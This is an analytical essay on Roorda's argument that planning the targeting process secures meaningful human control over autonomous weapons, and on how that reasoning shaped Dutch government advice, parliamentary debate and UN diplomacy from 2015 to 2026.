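Roorda puts the point more strongly in his conclusion, saying that complex weapons will "invariably" face tighter restrictions. That is too optimistic, because people also trust machines they do not understand. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft, as a case of operators deferring too readily to a computer.

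### Control, responsibility and the ethical objection

Roorda considers meaningful human control redundant because he takes it to mean human control "that results in lawful use of force". He is right on that definition, since the law already requires lawful use. The remaining question, which applies to any weapon, is how well the person deciding has assessed the consequences.

Some states at the UN talks hold a related view. Sari reports that several delegations objected to a requirement of "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, partly because it did not clearly reflect an existing legal rule. The chair's June 2026 draft still treats human judgement and control as necessary for compliance, but notes that this does not mean constant direct control.

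But the definition leaves out much of what others want the term to cover. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control should prevent unlawful harm, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Only the first of these aims concerns lawful results.

Roorda treats accountability mostly in a footnote. He argues that humans are responsible because they make the central decision, and that if wrongdoers might escape punishment, the remedy lies in criminal law, the jurisdiction of international tribunals and transparency. He adds, fairly, that the problem is not unique to these weapons, but that does not solve it. A war crime generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and an officer who checked everything carefully before a weapon went wrong may have had none of these. The programmers and manufacturers can point to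 their own limited roles.

The targeting process is also not very transparent. No independent institution monitors it while it is under way, and a military court can examine it only afterwards. If control consists mainly of good planning, outsiders can do little to check how much control there was.

Roorda gives the ethical objection even less attention, mentioning it in his introduction but never answering it directly. His premises suggest the answer that the machine decides nothing and a person has already decided to use force. This will not satisfy critics who think a human should decide about each person killed, since the officer who launches the tank hunter has chosen only a category of target. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the people under attack cannot appeal to the humanity of anyone on the other side. Others have defended the weapons against this objection. Heller (2023), in *The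 Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the idea that killing by these weapons is unacceptable because they are not human, an idea he considers central to nearly every critique.

Roorda's title refers to "ensuring" human control and lawful use, but he concedes that "lawful conduct is not guaranteed", even with humans in control and ample ways to restrict the weapon, because people can use any weapon unlawfully. His claim depends on states following steps like NATO's and on people continuing to make the critical decisions in light of the circumstances at the time. Those circumstances can change after the tank hunter is launched, when people can no longer revise their decision.

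## The argument in Dutch government policy since 2015

Part of Roorda's position was official Dutch thinking well over a year before he posted his paper. In July 2013, the government's legal advisers wrote in a report on armed drones that the same legal framework covers all weapons, including those that are wholly or partly autonomous. On 26 November 2013, the cabinet told parliament that the armed forces were not developing autonomous weapons and had no plans to, and that every weapon and every use of one must comply with international law.

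The cabinet still had no settled account of human control. When the ministers of foreign affairs and defence asked for advice in April 2015, they wrote that opinions on meaningful human control "differ widely". The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) answered that October in a joint report with the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV).

### The narrow loop and the wider loop

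The advisers' main contribution was to split "the loop" in two. In the *narrow loop*, the weapon selects and attacks a target. The *wider loop* is the whole targeting process around it, in which people set objectives, choose targets and weapons, and plan the attack. When the Harpy is used, people take part in the wider loop but not the narrow one.

A weapon that left people out of both would be *fully autonomous*. It would set the military objective itself and decide when and where to deploy. The advisers thought such a weapon was unlikely for decades and could not see why any state would want one. Roorda thought the same of a machine that ran the entire targeting process.

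Under their definition, people decide to deploy an ordinary autonomous weapon, it then selects and attacks targets that match predefined criteria, and nobody can stop the attack once it is launched. Because the definition includes a human decision to deploy, every weapon that meets it has at least one person in the wider loop. The definition therefore partly settles the question of human control before any particular attack is examined.

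The advisers applied the same reasoning to accountability. A rifleman decides to use force just before he fires, but with an autonomous weapon that decision comes earlier, when a commander deploys it and someone activates it. The advisers held that responsibility rests with the people who make that earlier decision. Under Dutch law a commander is liable for a war crime if he knowingly accepts a substantial risk that his actions will result in one. Sending a weapon into a setting it was not developed for, or giving it to badly trained operators, could meet that test. On this view, a long interval between activation and attack is a reason for restraint, and a commander cannot use it afterwards to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

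This works for recklessness, but the advisers admitted that, on the prevailing reading, the statute of the International Criminal Court does not cover it. That would leave a gap that only national courts could fill. They also considered cases in which people program and deploy a weapon correctly, but a technical fault or hacking still leads to a violation of the law. They saw no fundamental difference between this and the failure of any other weapon, though they granted that the risk grows with complexity.

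### Where the advisers differ from Roorda

Roorda thought the concept of meaningful human control was redundant. The advisers agreed with him that it required no new legal rule, and they adopted the same three components from Horowitz and Scharre that he had accepted. But they kept the concept as a standard that follows from existing law and military practice. They wanted it to serve as a benchmark in weapon reviews and a guide for designers, and they wanted states to write an "interpretative guide" with examples of good practice.

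The advisers also expected fewer lawful uses than Roorda, who wrote of "many situations". They would permit deployment only where it is "almost certain" that no violation will follow, and they thought such situations would be limited in number. Their examples are deployments on the high seas, under water, in the air and on sparsely populated land.

The advisers sided with Roorda on supervision after launch. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had demanded that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. The advisers replied that people have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult. This comparison has the same weakness as the comparison with a bullet, which is in the air only briefly.

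### Evidence of Roorda's influence

The report cites Roorda's paper in two of its 94 footnotes. Footnote 10 supports the description of the targeting process and lists its six phases. Footnote 48 supports a prediction that commanders will use highly complex weapons sparingly, since they may be unable to foresee what the weapons will do and may have to answer for it. The advisers do not cite him for the claim that planning amounts to human control, although footnote 10 appears in the passage that introduces the wider loop.

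The resemblance goes beyond the footnotes. Like Roorda, the advisers answered the phrase "out of the loop" by insisting that the weapon only carries out what people have decided. His paper probably contributed something to their advice.

But there are other explanations for the overlap. The six phases are NATO's, and a committee chaired by a retired lieutenant-general had other ways to learn about them. Since Gill and Ekelhof were involved with both the paper and the committee, ideas could have passed from the paper to the committee or the reverse. The advisers credited the phrase "beyond the wider loop" to Sean Welsh, who had published an article on autonomous weapons in *The Conversation* that April. The documents prove that the committee knew the paper and used it, but not whether the committee would have reached different conclusions without it.

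### The cabinet's endorsement

The foreign and defence ministers, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016), replied for the cabinet on 4 March 2016 in *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*. They accepted the advisers' definition, their concept of a wider loop and their view that no new rules were needed. They described the advice as supporting and supplementing existing policy, and did not mention Roorda.

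The cabinet rejected the development and use of fully autonomous weapons in advance, on the ground that no state could use them in accordance with international law. But it declined to support a moratorium on them for practical reasons. Much of the technology has civilian uses, nobody could define precisely what to prohibit, and only five of the 121 states in the UN weapons convention were in favour. The cabinet gave up very little by rejecting these weapons, because they did not exist and its advisers thought no state would want them, while a weapon like the Harpy remained permissible.

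Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert promised that when the ministry bought a weapon with autonomous functions, it would state explicitly that the weapon had passed a legal review. They also promised that the Netherlands would propose the interpretative guide at the UN talks in April 2016 and that the government would look at the advice again after five years.

### Objections in parliament

Members of the lower house submitted questions that April, and the ministers answered on 30 May. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) records the questions and answers.

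GroenLinks, the green party, wanted the government to insist on at least "on the loop" control, so that someone could intervene during the attack. The ministers did not answer this directly, but two other parties asked nearly the same thing. The ministers told the Socialist Party that weapons which select and attack targets by themselves already exist, and that what matters is careful human judgement beforehand and accountability afterwards. The liberal party D66 asked whether intervention should always remain possible during deployment. The ministers said no, because under the definition they used, a person can no longer intervene. This answer is weak because defining a category of weapons does not settle whether anyone ought to use them.

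D66 also raised a criticism by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, that targets and criteria programmed in advance can quickly become outdated as a battle changes, putting civilians at risk. The ministers replied that a commander must consider beforehand whether there are enough safeguards for civilians, even in rapidly changing circumstances. When the Socialists asked about weapons that stay in the air for a long time, the ministers similarly answered that the commander does not use the weapon if relevant changes may occur. They could give no exact limit because every situation is different.

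The ministers therefore conceded twice that, with the technology of the time, anyone could lawfully use such a weapon in only very few scenarios. They used the same reasoning as Roorda but reached a much narrower conclusion.

GroenLinks then asked whether the cabinet allowed more autonomy than the Red Cross advised. The ministers answered that the two definitions were similar, but quoted the Red Cross's doubt whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control while the weapon operates. They said they understood the reservation and agreed that unpredictable or fast-changing situations carry great risks, but held that control over the targeting process as a whole was enough if the weapon's use was otherwise lawful. In March they had wrongly claimed that the Red Cross also considered a moratorium unfeasible. The Netherlands Red Cross had since told them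 that the international committee had said nothing about feasibility.

Another reply is hard to reconcile with the cabinet's policy. GroenLinks asked about a weapon that attacks several times, and the ministers answered that *every* attack must be under meaningful human control. If the tank hunter destroys three tanks on one flight, a single decision to launch has to count as control over all three strikes. The ministers did not say how many strikes one decision can cover.

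The Socialists also doubted weapon reviews as a safeguard, because some types of landmine and cluster bomb had passed such reviews before states banned them. The ministers confirmed this, but explained that those weapons were still legal at the time and that a review tests whether someone *could* use a weapon lawfully, which does not prevent misuse. Dutch reviewers can therefore attach conditions to an approval. Reviews are thus useful for ruling out bad weapons, but they cannot replace judgement about a particular attack.

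The ministers did not name Roorda in these answers either. They mentioned the NATO volume that contains his chapter, but only to show that the alliance was interested in the subject. The debate was also somewhat hypothetical for the Netherlands, which, according to the Tweede Kamer record, owned no weapons that met the definition and had no plans to acquire any.

### The 2021 report

The government asked for its update in June 2020. In the resulting report, *The importance of regulation and investment*, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the legal committee changed their advice on two main points. They urged the Netherlands to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, in a new protocol to the UN weapons convention, and to regulate what they called *semi-autonomous* weapons, which can remain under human control. They wrote that the law had not changed since 2015, but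 that more states and armed groups were developing and using such weapons.

It is unclear how far the ban would reach, because the report contains two tests that do not agree.

One test of human control is whether people have any further part in the attack. The advisers kept their 2015 definition, but they also adopted Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels of autonomy and wrote that there is "no longer any human control" at the fifth level, which is where Roorda's tank hunter falls. In 2015 they would have considered the tank hunter under human control if the attack had been properly planned.

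The other test is whether the weapon learns. In their summary, the advisers describe the unlawful weapons as those that "self-learn rules" and attack without human involvement or the possibility of intervention. They follow an ethics committee of the French defence ministry in counting a weapon as semi-autonomous if it cannot change its programmed criteria and cannot initiate lethal force without human intervention. They place the Harpy in this group, although in 2015 it was their main example of a weapon that nobody can stop.

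So the first test would ban the tank-hunting weapon, which compares what its sensors detect with a fixed database, while the second would only regulate it. The second test fits the report as a whole better, because the advisers also wanted the Dutch armed forces to acquire semi-autonomous weapons and are unlikely to have listed the Harpy among them by accident. But the second test makes the ban much narrower than it sounds.

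The advisers dropped the language of loops, which they said had not helped the international talks, but extended the idea behind it. They argued that human control should run from design through procurement to use, and that no one person should exercise all of it. The more autonomous the weapon, the earlier in the process they wanted people to exercise control. This applies Roorda's reasoning as far back as the programmer but gives less weight to the decision central to his argument.

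Their proposed criteria also resemble his planning limits: a short operation, a small area, clearly defined targets and few civilians. They added two criteria that he did not have. Designers should make the weapon switch itself off if it operates for longer or over a larger area than planned, and operators should be able to watch it remotely and intervene, especially where it may kill. GroenLinks had asked for something close to the second of these in 2016.

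The Advisory Council on International Affairs gave up much of its earlier confidence about accountability. It accepted that a weapon might cause harm for which no individual is legally liable, because everyone involved did their job properly. Its remedy was strict liability for states, which would have to pay for damage from malfunctions and design flaws even if they were not at fault. Space law already contains such rules, but applying them to autonomous weapons would require a new treaty.

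### The Netherlands at the UN talks

In 2016 the Netherlands wanted a group of government experts that would discuss autonomous weapons without a mandate to negotiate restrictions. Most states in the convention agreed. The Tweede Kamer record lists twelve states that thought additional restrictions were necessary, including Mexico, Pakistan and Egypt.

By July 2022 the Dutch position had changed. In a joint working paper with Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden, the Netherlands proposed to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. The advisers had recommended the same division, but the wording is closer to the cabinet's in 2016. Roorda's tank hunter would probably be regulated rather than banned, because the officer who launches it belongs to a chain of command.

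A Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, became chair of the expert group in 2024. The chair drafts on behalf of all participants, so the group's texts do not state Dutch policy. The protocol that the advisers wanted does not yet exist, and a single large military power can delay it because the mandate from the November 2026 review conference requires consensus.

### The forecasts of 2015

The Advisory Council on International Affairs limited most of its 2015 predictions to ten years, a period that ended in October 2025.

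The prediction its legal argument depended on has held so far. People still decide whether to deploy these weapons, and there is no sign of one that sets its own military objectives. The advisers paid less attention to software that helps people make those decisions, such as NATO's Maven system.

They correctly expected swarms to become operational within the decade. According to the Advisory Council on International Affairs, Israel became the first country to actively operate AI-controlled drone swarms about six years later, during fighting in Gaza.

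The advisers underestimated how quickly searching weapons would spread. In 2015 they expected these weapons to play a limited part in modern conflicts. Azerbaijan then used the Harpy and other self-guided munitions in its 2020 war with Armenia, and the advisers soon described the growth in military use as rapid and alarming. They also did not foresee how opinion among governments would shift. They had dismissed a moratorium partly because so few states supported one, but 98 now favour binding rules. Although binding rules are a weaker demand than a moratorium, lack of support is no longer much of an argument against regulation.

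The advisers' forecast about artificial intelligence has held up worst. They thought it highly unlikely that computers would overcome even part of their weakness in contextual and qualitative reasoning in the short or medium term. General-purpose AI models now do a great deal of such reasoning. The advisers separately predicted that, in most situations, weapons would be unable to weigh military advantage against civilian harm by themselves. Progress in general reasoning does not refute that prediction, because a model that can discuss proportionality well may still judge it badly from a drone's sensor data while an enemy is trying to deceive it.
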